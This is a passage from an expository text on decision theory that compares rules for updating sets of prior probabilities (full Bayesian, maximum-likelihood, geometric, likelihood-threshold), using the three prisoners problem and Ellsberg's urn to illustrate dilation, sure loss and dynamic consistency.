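The guard says "Ben" with probability (1 + q)/3, and Adam's chance is then q/(1 + q). If the guard says "Carl", Adam's chance is (1 - q)/(2 - q). Full Bayesian updating keeps every value of q, so Adam's chance ranges from 0 to 1/2 after either answer. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only q = 1 after "Ben" and only q = 0 after "Carl", so Adam's chance is 1/2 in both cases.

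The geometric rule keeps only the mass that lies wholly inside the event. When the news is "Ben", the only such mass is on Carl's pardon, so Adam's chance of a pardon is 0. Augustin and Schollmeyer show that this rule is the reverse of maximum-likelihood updating, because it conditions the priors that made the news least probable rather than most probable.

| Rule | Adam's chance before | After "Ben" | After "Carl" |
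|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Maximum likelihood, Dempster-Shafer | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who assumes that the guard tosses a fair coin when he has a choice (q = 1/2) gets 1/3 after either answer. Gong and Meng point out that neither the story nor the guard's answer gives any reason for this assumption, though many people find it obvious.

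### When the range widens

Every prior put Adam's chance at 1/3, but after either answer, the full Bayesian agent's range runs from 0 to 1/2. This is an example of dilation, in which the updated range of an event's probability contains the original range and is wider, whichever piece of news arrives. Dilation is strict if the updated range always extends further at both ends, as it does here.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) worked out when dilation happens. They proved that the set must contain a prior under which the event A and the news E are independent, a result Gong and Meng use. In strict dilation, the lowest probability of A after E is lower than any prior gave A beforehand, so E lowers the probability of A under the prior that produces this minimum. Similarly, E raises the probability of A under the prior that produces the maximum. A convex set also contains every weighted average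 of these two priors, and at some point between them E must switch from lowering A's probability to raising it. At that point A and E are independent. For the prisoners, this happens at q = 1/2.

When all the priors agree on the probability of A, the converse also holds. If E lowers the probability of A under one prior and raises it under another, the range widens at both ends after E. It also widens after not-E, which moves the probability in the opposite direction under each prior. The announcement about yellow did not dilate the probability of red in Ellsberg's urn because ruling out another colour can't lower the probability of red under any composition.

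Gong and Meng take a more extreme puzzle from Andrew Gelman. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. Nobody has any idea who will win. A witness reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would happen if the witness had reported the opposite.

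Even if the coin is independent of the fight, it is not independent of whether the two results agree, unless the boxer's probability of winning, r, is 1/2. The results agree with probability r/2 + (1 - r)/2, which is 1/2, so the probability of heads given agreement is r. If the boxer was certain to win, for example, agreement means heads. Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, traces the puzzlement over dilation to the mistake of assuming independence where it does not hold.

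In this version, maximum-likelihood updating keeps every prior, because every value of r made agreement equally probable. The agent therefore has the same range from 0 to 1. Gong and Meng's own version also allows any dependence between the coin and the fight. There, the likeliest priors are those that made agreement certain, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

Another of their examples is a hypothetical election poll with two questions, one about voting intention and one about party. Forty percent of respondents answer both, 20% give only their vote, 20% give only their party and 20% answer neither. Because 40% don't give their vote, the share voting for Clinton could be anywhere between 30% and 70%. The table shows what happens to this range when the agent learns a respondent's party. The numbers are symmetrical, so it doesn't matter which party it is.

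| Rule | Lowest probability of a Clinton vote | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Full Bayesian | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Maximum likelihood, Dempster-Shafer | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Geometric | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Dempster-Shafer conditioning dilates the range slightly, while the geometric rule narrows it whichever answer arrives, an effect Gong and Meng call contraction. They prove that, for a convex capacity and a yes-or-no question, whenever one of these two rules dilates a range, the other contracts it. Contraction is as odd as dilation, because if an agent knows that any answer will let it exclude the same extreme values, it is hard to see why it hasn't excluded them already.

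### A loss the agent can foresee

Before he asks, Adam knows that his chance will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 under maximum-likelihood updating and fall to 0 under the geometric rule, whatever the guard says. A rule incurs sure loss when the updated range lies wholly above the original one after every possible piece of news, or wholly below it after every piece.

The name comes from betting. Suppose Adam owns a ticket that pays $60 if he has the pardon, and he cares only about its expected payoff. Before asking, he values it at $20 and would sell it for $21. If he then uses maximum-likelihood updating, he values it at $30 after either answer and would buy it back for $29. These trades leave him $8 worse off than if he had kept the ticket, whoever has the pardon. With the geometric rule, he would buy such a ticket for $19 beforehand and sell it for $1 afterwards.

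A full Bayesian agent would refuse the second trade. After the guard's answer, the ticket is worth anywhere from $0 to $30. An agent that judges each trade by its worst case will pay nothing for it and won't sell it for less than $30.

Gong and Meng give a short proof that full Bayesian updating never incurs sure loss. Under the prior that gave A its lowest probability, that probability is an average of the updated probabilities after each possible piece of news, so at least one of them is no higher than the average. After that piece of news, the agent's range extends at least as low as before. The same argument applies to the highest probability. So the range can't move wholly up after every possible piece of news, wholly down after every one, or contract after every one.

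Maximum-likelihood updating goes wrong because it makes Adam's assumption about the guard depend on the answer. After "Ben", he assumes that the guard names Ben whenever he truthfully can. After "Carl", he assumes that the guard names Carl whenever he truthfully can. The first assumption would be correct if Adam had asked "Will Ben die?" and heard "yes", because his chance would then be 1/2. But a "no" would have reduced his chance to 0. Under maximum-likelihood updating, Adam treats "Ben" as a "yes" about Ben and "Carl" as a "yes" about Carl, so his chance rises after either answer, without the possible fall that should balance the rise.

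Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that conditioning needs a protocol, which specifies what the agent could have learned as well as what it did learn. The prisoners' story leaves out one part of the protocol, q. In his *Comment* on Gong and Meng's article, Shafer (2021) agrees that updating becomes problematic when probabilities are imprecise, and he examines the history of updating to find its limits.

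The mistake also affects a decision that should be easy. Suppose that after hearing "Ben", Adam may swap fates with Carl, as a Monty Hall contestant may switch doors. Carl's chance is 1/(1 + q), which is at least 1/2 and so never lower than Adam's. Gong and Meng conclude that Adam should swap under any of the rules. But a maximum-likelihood agent puts both chances at 1/2 and sees no gain from swapping, even though always swapping with the prisoner the guard didn't name succeeds with probability 2/3 for every q.

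Gong and Meng think that how serious sure loss is depends on what the ranges mean. If a range gives the prices at which the agent will trade, sure loss is unacceptable, while dilation only keeps the agent out of some bets. If a range estimates an unknown true probability, they find dilation more troubling, because estimates are meant to get narrower and two reasonable estimates needn't overlap. Wheeler interprets ranges as prices and treats avoiding sure loss as a basic requirement, which rules out Dempster-Shafer conditioning and the geometric rule except where they can't cause sure loss. That interpretation fits an agent that uses its set of priors to choose between acts.

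Liu and Martin (2021), in *Comment*, propose a test that does not involve betting. For any claim and any α between 0 and 1, the probability that the claim is true and the agent's highest probability for it is α or less must be at most α, whatever q is. The maximum-likelihood agent gives "Adam will die" a probability of 1/2 after either answer, but the claim is true with probability 2/3, so the agent fails at α = 1/2. The geometric rule fails because it gives Adam's pardon a probability of 0, when the actual probability is 1/3.

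Full Bayesian updating passes Liu and Martin's test. So does leaving Adam's chance at 1/3, which they prefer because it is more precise. However, the test averages over the guard's possible answers, and Adam has heard only one of them. If q is 1, prisoners in his position who hear "Ben" are pardoned half the time and those who hear "Carl" never are, so 1/3 is wrong for both groups. Gong and Meng (2021) raise a similar objection about relevance in *Rejoinder*. They add that sometimes only the full range from 0 to 1 passes the test, as with the winner of the boxer's fight.

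### Is dilation a defect?

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that an agent with one prior always has reason to accept free information before making a final decision. An agent that expects dilation may prefer not to hear the information, because it would make the agent's beliefs less precise.

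The natural defence is that Adam doesn't know less. Before he asked, q made no difference to his chance, because the guard's habits have no effect on who gets the pardon. But among prisoners who have heard "Ben", as Adam now has, the proportion with the pardon depends on q. The wide range correctly reflects that he has received a signal without knowing what it means. He still knows how the possibilities fit together. Gong and Meng show that if x is his chance after "Ben", his chance after "Carl" must be (1 - 2x)/(2 - 3x). For example, if one is 1/2, the other is 0. Weighting the two chances by the probabilities of the answers always gives 1/3.

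But the defence covers only the range of beliefs, and the agent also has to make decisions. Suppose the ticket that pays $60 on Adam's pardon costs $15. Before the guard speaks, it is worth $20 under every prior, so Adam would buy it. After either answer, its worst-case value is $0, so he declines. Declining is right after "Ben" only if q is below 1/3, and after "Carl" only if q is above 2/3, so no value of q makes it right after both answers. By declining whatever he hears, Adam gives up an expected profit of $5 under every prior in his set.

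Gong and Meng describe this as a form of overfitting, since the rule finds its extreme case separately for each answer. Full Bayesian updating therefore has part of the same fault as maximum-likelihood updating, which also assumes a different guard after each answer. However, the full Bayesian agent never commits to any one guard.

Wheeler would keep the updating rule and blame the decision rule. He says that under some decision rules for sets of priors, free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, though he concedes that no single decision rule is best in every respect. This is a good answer for someone who can give up maxmin expected utility, but it doesn't help an agent that uses that rule.

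Wheeler also compares dilation to George Akerlof's market for used cars, where sellers suffer from knowing more than buyers do. This comparison is weaker than his other arguments, because the sellers suffer from how buyers respond to what they know, whereas nobody in the prison responds to what Adam has learnt.

### Starting from total ignorance

In the prisoners' case, the priors had much in common. Suppose instead that C contains every distribution over the states, so that the probability of any event that is neither certain nor impossible ranges from 0 to 1 across C. The agent then learns E.

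Under full Bayesian updating, the new set contains every distribution over the states in E. Each was already in C as a prior that gave E probability 1, and Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same set, because it keeps only the priors that gave E the highest probability, which is 1, and these are exactly the distributions over the states in E. Dempster-Shafer conditioning starts with all its mass on the set of all states and moves it to E, which again puts no constraint on how likely the states in E are. The geometric rule is undefined because no mass was on subsets of E.

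The agent has ruled out the states outside E and learnt nothing else. If each state is a complete sequence of draws from an urn, the agent could watch a thousand black balls come out and still think the probability of black on the next draw might be anything from 0 to 1. Keeping only the priors whose likelihood is above some fraction of the highest would not help, since every prior that was certain of E would still be kept.

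Hill, whose model includes full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating as special cases, attributes the problem to information that a single set of priors omits. The set records which distributions the agent has ruled out but not how confident the agent is in each belief. A person who knows almost nothing about an urn may still weakly suspect that a long run of black balls makes another one likely. If the suspicion is too weak to exclude any prior, the set does not reflect it, so no rule that uses only the set can take it into account.

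Gong and Meng prove that if the probability of an event A ranges from 0 to 1, and the lowest probability of E is above zero, learning E leaves A's range unchanged under both full Bayesian updating and the geometric rule. Maximum-likelihood updating can narrow it. In Ellsberg's urn, one announcement of "not yellow" made the maximum-likelihood agent certain that there were no yellow balls. If C contains a prior certain of each composition, the full Bayesian agent's probability that there are no yellow balls still ranges from 0 to 1.

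In their reply to the comments, Gong and Meng call ignorance a "fatal attraction" for full Bayesian updating and consider this flaw as serious as sure loss. Many statisticians want to begin an analysis without prior opinions, and a rule that can never move beyond that state is useless to them. Augustin and Schollmeyer agree that the rule can't learn from such a start and recommend likelihood thresholds as a compromise. A threshold works here because the priors agree on the probability of each colour given each composition, but under total ignorance there is no such agreement.

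### When repeated evidence narrows the range

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model lets a full Bayesian agent start with no opinion about the next observation and still learn from counts. Each prior acts like a record of s imaginary earlier draws, and the priors differ in the colours of those draws. After n black balls in N real draws, the probability that the next ball is black ranges from n/(N + s), if none of the imaginary draws were black, to (n + s)/(N + s), if all were. With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 at the start, 1/3 to 1 after one black ball, and 5/6 to 1 after ten black balls in a row.

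This doesn't contradict Gong and Meng's theorem, which requires the news's lowest probability across the set of priors to be above zero. Walley's model doesn't meet that condition, because it includes priors that give black on the first draw a probability as close to zero as one likes. Augustin and Schollmeyer explain that the model can learn because it excludes extreme priors, such as one that puts all its probability on a single composition of the urn.

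Excluding only the certain priors is not always enough. There must also be a common limit on how strongly the priors can favour a false hypothesis. The earlier agent's priors divided their weight between two compositions of Ellsberg's urn, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. Each announcement of "not yellow" divides the odds in favour of the first composition by three, and the agent learnt from ten announcements because no prior gave that composition a weight above 9/10. If the set instead contained priors with arbitrarily high odds in favour of the first composition, and the urn in fact had no yellow balls, then after any number of announcements some priors would still favour the wrong composition by a thousand to one. The range would never narrow, even though enough announcements would correct any single prior.

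More data can even widen the range. Zimper proved this for neo-additive capacities, the kind that Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey's agent used when it put 70% of its weight on a probability judgement and split the rest between the best and worst payoffs. Let d be the weight that the agent withholds from its judgement, and p(E) the probability that the judgement gives E. Under full Bayesian updating, the withheld weight after E is

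d / [d + (1 - d) × p(E)].

A longer record of observations is always less probable than a shorter one, so p(E) falls towards zero and the withheld weight rises towards one. The table shows this for an agent that starts with d = 0.3 and judges a coin to be fair and its tosses independent.

| Tosses observed | Withheld weight | Range for heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
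| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.001 to 0.999 |

The range grows in this way however the coin lands. A maxmin agent's set of priors contains every mixture that puts 70% of its weight on the fair coin and 30% on any distribution. One such distribution assigns probability 1 to the exact sequence that occurred followed by heads, and another assigns probability 1 to the same sequence followed by tails. After ten tosses, the probability each assigned to the observed sequence is about a thousand times the fair coin's, so updating gives each nearly all the weight in its mixture.

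Maximum-likelihood updating keeps exactly these priors and gives the same ranges. The geometric rule discards them and keeps the priors that put their 30% on sequences that did not occur, so its agent becomes certain that the coin is fair. Zimper's result covers that rule too when the agent gives some weight to the best payoff. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman report a related effect in *Divisive conditioning* (1997). In certain models from robust Bayesian statistics, dilation appears asymptotically as data accumulate.

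The priors in Walley's model disagree about the contents of the urn, but under all of them past draws are evidence about the next one. The coin agent's priors disagree about what past tosses imply, with the same tosses pointing to heads under some priors and to tails under others. Watching more tosses can't settle which of these priors is right.

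## Conflicts between earlier plans and updated choices

An agent can plan how to respond to expected news, but its updating rule may then lead it to choose differently. Hanany and Klibanoff show this with a dynamic version of Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball and will announce whether it is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the agent chooses between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black. If it is yellow, the agent receives a payoff fixed in advance, which is nothing in one version and $100 in the other. The table again uses the full range of compositions.

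| Payoff on yellow | Best plan beforehand | Full Bayesian choice after "not yellow" | Maximum-likelihood choice after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Red (1/3 against 0) | Red (1/3 against 0) | Black (2/3 against 1/3) |
| $100 | Black (2/3 against 1/3) | Red (1/3 against 0) | Black (2/3 against 1/3) |

The full Bayesian agent abandons its plan to bet on black when yellow pays $100, and the maximum-likelihood agent abandons its plan to bet on red when yellow pays nothing.

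After the announcement, the two versions offer the same choice, since the agent can no longer receive the payoff on yellow. A rule that ignores this payoff must produce the same preference between red and black in both versions, but an agent with Ellsberg's preferences planned to choose red in one and black in the other. Any such rule therefore conflicts with one of the plans, unless it leaves the agent indifferent between red and black.

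Consequentialism and dynamic consistency can conflict when an agent has a set of priors. Consequentialism requires that choices after an event depend neither on what the agent would have received had the event not occurred nor on the other options on offer. Dynamic consistency requires the plan that was best beforehand to remain best after the agent learns of the event. The axioms of Pires and of Gilboa and Schmeidler are both partial forms of dynamic consistency, as Cheng points out, so an agent can satisfy either and still abandon an earlier plan. The conflict also depends on reduction, the assumption that the agent cares only about the final payoff in each state and not about how the uncertainty unfolds. Hanany and Klibanoff cite results showing that these three conditions, with some standard assumptions, imply expected utility with a single prior and Bayes' rule. An agent with a set of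 priors therefore usually has to give up one of the three.

### What an agent would pay not to be told

Suppose the full Bayesian agent foresees its own reversal. When yellow pays $100, it can bet on black-or-yellow without hearing the announcement, which is worth 2/3. If it hears the announcement, it will switch to red and hold a bet on red-or-yellow, worth 1/3. It would therefore give up as much as 1/3 of the prize's utility to avoid hearing the announcement. The maximum-likelihood agent would give up the same amount when yellow pays nothing, because the announcement would lead it to choose black, worth 0 beforehand, instead of red, worth 1/3. In the other version of the problem, each agent follows its plan and the announcement does no harm.

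The maximum-likelihood case shows that aversion to information doesn't require dilation. After learning "not yellow", the maximum-likelihood agent has a single distribution, but it still would have paid to avoid the information.

An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal can lose money whatever happens. Suppose that utility is proportional to money and a full Bayesian agent holds a bet on red-or-yellow. It will pay $30 to exchange this for a bet on black-or-yellow, which it values $33 higher. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so the agent is $30 poorer than if it had kept the first bet. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will pay another $30 to switch back to red, which leaves it with its original bet and $60 poorer.

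This is consistent with Gong and Meng's proof that full Bayesian updating never incurs sure loss. Their proof concerns ranges of probability, and an agent that used those ranges as trading prices would accept an exchange only if it improved the agent's position under every prior. Replacing red with black fails that test, because it makes the bet worse whenever the urn has fewer than 30 black balls. The maxmin agent instead compares the worst cases of the two holdings, which occur under different compositions of the urn.

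### Rectangular sets

Some sets of priors never produce the conflict. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002; journal version 2003), Epstein and Schneider fix in advance the possible announcements at each stage. They call a set rectangular if it contains every distribution that takes the probabilities of the announcements from one prior in the set and the probabilities given each announcement from any others.

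With a rectangular set, the agent can find the worst case inside E, the worst case outside E and the worst probability of E separately, and some prior in the set combines all three. The payoff on yellow then can't affect which prior is worst for a bet on red or black, and it was this effect that caused the reversal on the urn. Assuming that every prior gives each event a positive probability, Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent with maxmin preferences at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates every prior.

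The urn's set is not rectangular. In Epstein and Schneider's version, the number of black balls is between 15 and 45. If there are 15, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/2. If there are 45, the probability of red given "not yellow" is 30/75, or 2/5. Multiplying these gives red a probability of 1/5, as if the urn held 18 red balls. Other combinations give red a probability as high as 5/9, as if there were 50. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one must include all these combinations, even though the agent knows that exactly 30 balls are red.

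| Bet | Lowest chance, original set | Lowest chance, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Black | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red-or-yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Black-or-yellow | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The agent now prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow from the start, so it plans to take red in both versions and does so. It becomes consistent by giving up one of Ellsberg's choices. Epstein and Schneider accept this and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings with ambiguity. They also say the enlarged set shouldn't be read as a list of what the agent considers possible, since it combines that list with the agent's reasoning about later stages.

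They find rectangular sets natural when the agent describes its uncertainty one step at a time. For example, an agent might think that a price will go up or down by one unit each day and that the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever has happened so far. Any description of this kind, including one in which the range changes with past prices, generates exactly one rectangular set, so an analyst who starts with one never has to enlarge the set to make it rectangular.

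A set is rectangular only relative to particular news. If the announcement were about whether the ball is red, the urn's original set would already be rectangular, because every prior gives red the same probability. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, object that if the news is restricted in this way, the theory can't be used to analyse people who choose what to find out. A similar condition applies beyond the maxmin rule. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, derive one for a model in which the agent averages over priors instead of considering only the worst.

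### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep both of Ellsberg's choices and allow any announcement that has positive probability under every prior, but they give up consequentialism. Their agent remembers the plan it chose and the menu it chose from. After learning E, it looks for priors under which the plan is at least as good as every other plan on the menu that pays the same outside E. It keeps at least one of these priors, and may also keep any prior under which the plan's value given E is at least as high as under that one.

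The supporting prior gives the plan its lowest value over the surviving set, and under that prior no alternative is worth more than the plan. An alternative's lowest value over the set can't be higher than its value under this one prior. So no alternative looks better than the plan after the update, and the updated preferences are consistent with the plan.

For the urn with the full range of compositions, the agent plans to take red when yellow pays nothing. Red is at least as good as black if there are at most 30 black balls, so the most cautious version of the rule keeps all of those compositions. The updated probability of red then ranges from 1/2 to 1. The agent values red at 1/2 and black at 0, so it takes red as planned. When yellow pays $100, the agent plans to take black and keeps the compositions with at least 30 black balls. It then values black at 1/2 and red at 1/3, so it again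 follows its plan.

Both sets include the composition with exactly 30 black balls. An agent could keep only that one in both versions and be indifferent between red and black, which would break neither plan. Hanany and Klibanoff close this escape by adding a third option, a hedge. Let the hedge pay a utility of 0.6 on red and on black, with the payoff on yellow unchanged. Beforehand it is worth 0.2 when yellow pays nothing and 0.6 when yellow pays $100, so the original plans are still best, at 1/3 and 2/3. But after the announcement the hedge is worth 0.6 for certain. To stay with red, the agent must now restrict itself to compositions with at most 20 black balls, and to stay with black it needs at least 45. No composition is in both groups. (A full Bayesian agent would take the hedge both times, breaking both plans.)

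Remembering the plan isn't enough without the menu. Suppose the plan pays 2 on red and 1 on either other colour, which is worth about 1.33 beforehand. Consider two possible alternatives to it, each worth 1.30:

| Alternative | Red | Black | Yellow | Plan survives if the lowest updated probability of red is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More on red | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1 | At most 0.4 |
| More on black | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1 | At least 2/3 |

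The news and the plan are the same in both rows, but no single set of updated priors works for both. Hanany and Klibanoff prove in general that a dynamically consistent rule for maxmin preferences must depend on the menu. They also prove that, under any such rule, a plan that was strictly best beforehand is sometimes only tied for best afterwards.

The rule is hard to accept as an account of belief. After hearing the same announcement about the same urn, the agent concludes that there are at most 20 black balls or at least 45 depending on what a yellow ball would have paid, though that payoff is no evidence about the urn. The rule makes better sense as a way of sticking to a decision. Hanany and Klibanoff compare it to Edward McClennen's idea of resolute choice, in which a person carries out the best plan even if they later prefer to do something else. But a resolute agent could remember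 its plan and follow it without changing its beliefs about the urn to fit.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, belongs with this approach because its update also depends on the payoff outside the event. The agent keeps every prior. For each one, it carries forward the probabilities of the states in E, without dividing them by the probability of E, and a constant equal to the expected utility that the prior assigned to what lies outside E. For the prior with parameter b, the probabilities are 1/3 for red and b for black, and the constant is t(2/3 - b), where t is the utility paid on yellow. The agent then adds the constant to each option's expected utility on E and ranks options by their lowest total across the priors, which is the same calculation as before the news. It therefore keeps both plans, choosing red when t is 0 and black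 when t is 1.

The update then rescales these totals so that a payoff of 0 throughout E is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 throughout E is worth 1. When yellow pays nothing, red is worth 1 and black 0. When yellow pays $100, red is worth 1/3 and black 2/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler's family of rules gives the same values when the fixed act h is the worst or the best outcome, respectively. They had to choose h by convention, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent in effect uses what yellow would have paid.

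Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to remember the menu. Their proof doesn't apply to it because the proof assumes that updated preferences are again maxmin preferences over a set of probability distributions. With a middling payoff on yellow, the infra-Bayesian agent's preferences may no longer have that form, as happened under the rules with a middling h, and the constants allow for this. The agent does, however, have to keep track of what it would have received in circumstances it now knows didn't arise.

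### Planning around the reversal

Another response is to keep the updating rule and have the agent anticipate the reversal. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, studies consistent planning, an idea from Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people whose tastes change over time. At each point, the agent works out what it will do later and then picks the best plan among those it will follow.

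Siniscalchi adds an earlier decision to the urn example. Before the announcement, the agent can take a safe option that pays 0.5 if the ball is red or black, or wait and choose between the two bets afterwards. A yellow ball pays the same either way. The agent updates every prior, so it knows that it will choose red if it waits.

| Payoff on yellow | Safe option | Wait, then red | Wait, then black |
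|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When yellow pays nothing, the agent waits. When yellow pays $100, it would most like to wait and then take black, but it can't be sure it would take black later, so it chooses the safe option. It would pay to have the bet on red removed from the later menu, because it could then wait and be certain of taking black. Siniscalchi uses preferences of this kind, which rank whole decision trees instead of single acts, to axiomatize consistent planning. An observer can then test, without treating the agent as a series of separate selves with conflicting aims, whether it foresees its later choices.

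The planner gives up dynamic consistency and often does worse, by its own earlier standard, than it would if it could bind itself. How much worse is clear from Siniscalchi's example of a useful signal. The signal reads A or B, and the agent wins a prize if it correctly names the true state, which is also A or B. The set contains two priors and all their averages. With Siniscalchi's small error probability set at 5%, they are as follows:

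| Signal and state | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both B | 0 | 0.90 |
| Signal A, state B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Signal B, state A | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under every prior, the signal is right 90% of the time, so the plan of following it is worth 0.90. Always naming A, or always naming B, has a worst case of only 0.05. But if the agent sees signal A and updates every prior, naming A has a worst case of 0, because under the second prior signal A occurs only by mistake. Naming B has a worst case of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, under the first prior. The agent therefore bets against the signal, and by symmetry it does the same after signal B, so it wins only 10% of the time.

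Siniscalchi concludes that information and commitment can be alternatives. An agent that can bind itself, perhaps by contract or by delegating the choice to a machine, gains 0.85 from the signal, while an agent without that ability gains 0.05. The signal is still worth having here, but Siniscalchi notes that in other cases the agent would rationally pay to avoid information.

Maximum-likelihood updating avoids this failure. Signal A had a probability of 0.95 under the first prior and 0.05 under the second, so the agent keeps only the first and names A. Full Bayesian updating also keeps the second prior, which leads the agent to bet against a signal that is 90% reliable under every prior. This is a much worse failure than either reversal in the urn example. That example showed that both rules must sometimes make the agent abandon an earlier plan, but it did not show that the abandoned plans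 are equally sensible.

### Caring about when news arrives

The remaining option is to give up reduction and let an agent value the same final payoffs differently depending on how it learns about them. Wang did this by defining preferences over payoffs together with the flow of information. His consistency axiom applies only to prospects that come with the same information. A bet with the announcement and the same bet without it are different prospects, so an agent can prefer black in one case and red in the other without reversing its preference.

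An agent that updates every prior works backwards from the announcement. When yellow pays $100, the agent first replaces each branch with its value after the news, which is 1 on "yellow" and, on "not yellow", 1/3 if it will take red or 0 if it will take black. It then evaluates each plan at the least favourable probability of yellow, which gives 1/3 for taking red and 0 for taking black, so it never planned to take black after hearing "not yellow". Without the announcement, the bet on black-or-yellow is still worth 2/3. The agent would again pay up to 1/3 not to be told, but now because it dislikes getting the news in that form, not because it expects to depart from its plan.

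Working backwards can never raise the value of a fixed bet for this agent, because each branch gets its own worst prior, whereas a single calculation uses one prior throughout. Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, treats the matter more generally and shows that ambiguity aversion can make a dynamically consistent agent averse to partial information. The exact condition for this is a form of ambiguity aversion that Li calls Event Complementarity. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, study agents who only partly know what signals mean, and likewise find that information can have negative value, depending on the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

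This aversion goes further than the consistent planner's. Suppose the agent already holds the bet on black-or-yellow and has no more choices to make. The bet is worth 2/3 of the prize if the agent learns the colour all at once, but 0 if it first learns whether the ball is yellow. The agent would therefore pay up to 2/3 of the prize to avoid that first announcement. The consistent planner would pay nothing, because the announcement can't affect any later choice.

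Gul and Pesendorfer also let the order of events matter, but they change the updating rule. In their main example, an agent wins if a ball from an urn of unknown composition is blue and a fair coin lands heads, or if the ball is green and the coin lands tails. An agent who sees the ball first is left with a bet on the fair coin, so the original bet is as good as a bet on the coin, whereas an agent who sees the coin first is left with a bet on the unknown urn. Gul and Pesendorfer think an ambiguity-averse person may reasonably prefer to see the ball first.

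Proxy updating is a rule for belief functions. If a set of states has mass and overlaps several possible announcements, the agent divides the mass among them in proportion to how many of the set's states each contains, then applies Bayes' rule. On Ellsberg's urn, the mass of 2/3 on {black, yellow} splits evenly, so after "not yellow" black and red each have mass 1/3 and therefore probability 1/2. When yellow pays $100, the agent's best option is worth 2/3 without the announcement and 1/2 with it, so the agent would pay 1/6 not to be told. It would pay the same amount if yellow paid nothing.

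Proxy updating satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's condition that "not all news can be bad news", meaning that a bet worth at most c after every possible announcement was worth at most c before. Full Bayesian updating violates this condition when it makes the prisoner Adam's ticket worth $20 before the guard speaks and $0 after either answer. Under proxy updating, Adam's chance of a pardon remains 1/3 because the mass on his pardon splits evenly between the guard's two possible answers. But this even split amounts to assuming, without support, that the guard tosses a fair coin. The split also depends on how finely the agent describes the states. If the agent counted plain yellow and striped yellow balls as separate possibilities, black would get only a third of the mass it shares with yellow, and the probability of red after "not yellow" would rise from 1/2 to 3/5.

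## Rules between the two extremes

After ten draws from Ellsberg's urn without a yellow ball, an agent that updates every prior still uses one under which that run was 59,049 times less probable than under another. An agent that keeps only the likeliest priors may drop a composition after one draw because its likelihood was 89/90 of the highest. Several economists have proposed rules that discard priors that fit the data far worse than the best one but keep those that fit almost as well.

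### A likelihood threshold

The simplest such rule fixes a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent keeps every prior whose probability for the observed event is at least λ times the highest in the set, then applies Bayes' rule to each. The rule reduces to full Bayesian updating when λ = 0 and to maximum-likelihood updating when λ = 1. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) uses it to study long-run learning, and *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) supplies axioms for it.

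In Ellsberg's urn, the highest prior probability of "not yellow" is 1, so a threshold of 1/2 keeps the priors with b of at least 1/6. Red and black then each have updated probabilities ranging from 1/3 to 2/3, and the agent is indifferent between the two bets. It bets on red, as the full Bayesian agent does, if the threshold is lower, and on black if it is higher.

The rule looks best when evidence accumulates. Take the repeated draws without yellow again, with a set that includes a prior certain of each composition. The full Bayesian agent still values a bet on black at 0 after any number of draws, while the maximum-likelihood agent values it at 2/3 after the first. A composition with y yellow balls gives n such draws a probability of (1 - y/90)^n, so the worst composition to pass the threshold has 1 - y/90 close to λ^(1/n). The bet is therefore worth about λ^(1/n) - 1/3, or 0 if that is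 negative. (Averages of compositions give almost the same figure.)

| Draws without yellow | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The choice of threshold matters a great deal after one draw and hardly at all after a hundred.

These figures assume that the agent applies the threshold to the whole record. If it tested each draw separately, a composition with 24 yellow balls would pass a threshold of 1/2 every time, since it gives each draw a probability of 0.73. But after ten draws, its likelihood is less than 1/20 of the highest. Kovach shows that applying a threshold in steps can also give the first piece of news too much influence, as it did for the doctor who found the fever before the rash. Epstein and Schneider avoid both problems by selecting again from the original set in each period.

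### Three forecasters

Kovach illustrates the rule with a saver who consults three forecasters about whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. The saver then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth.

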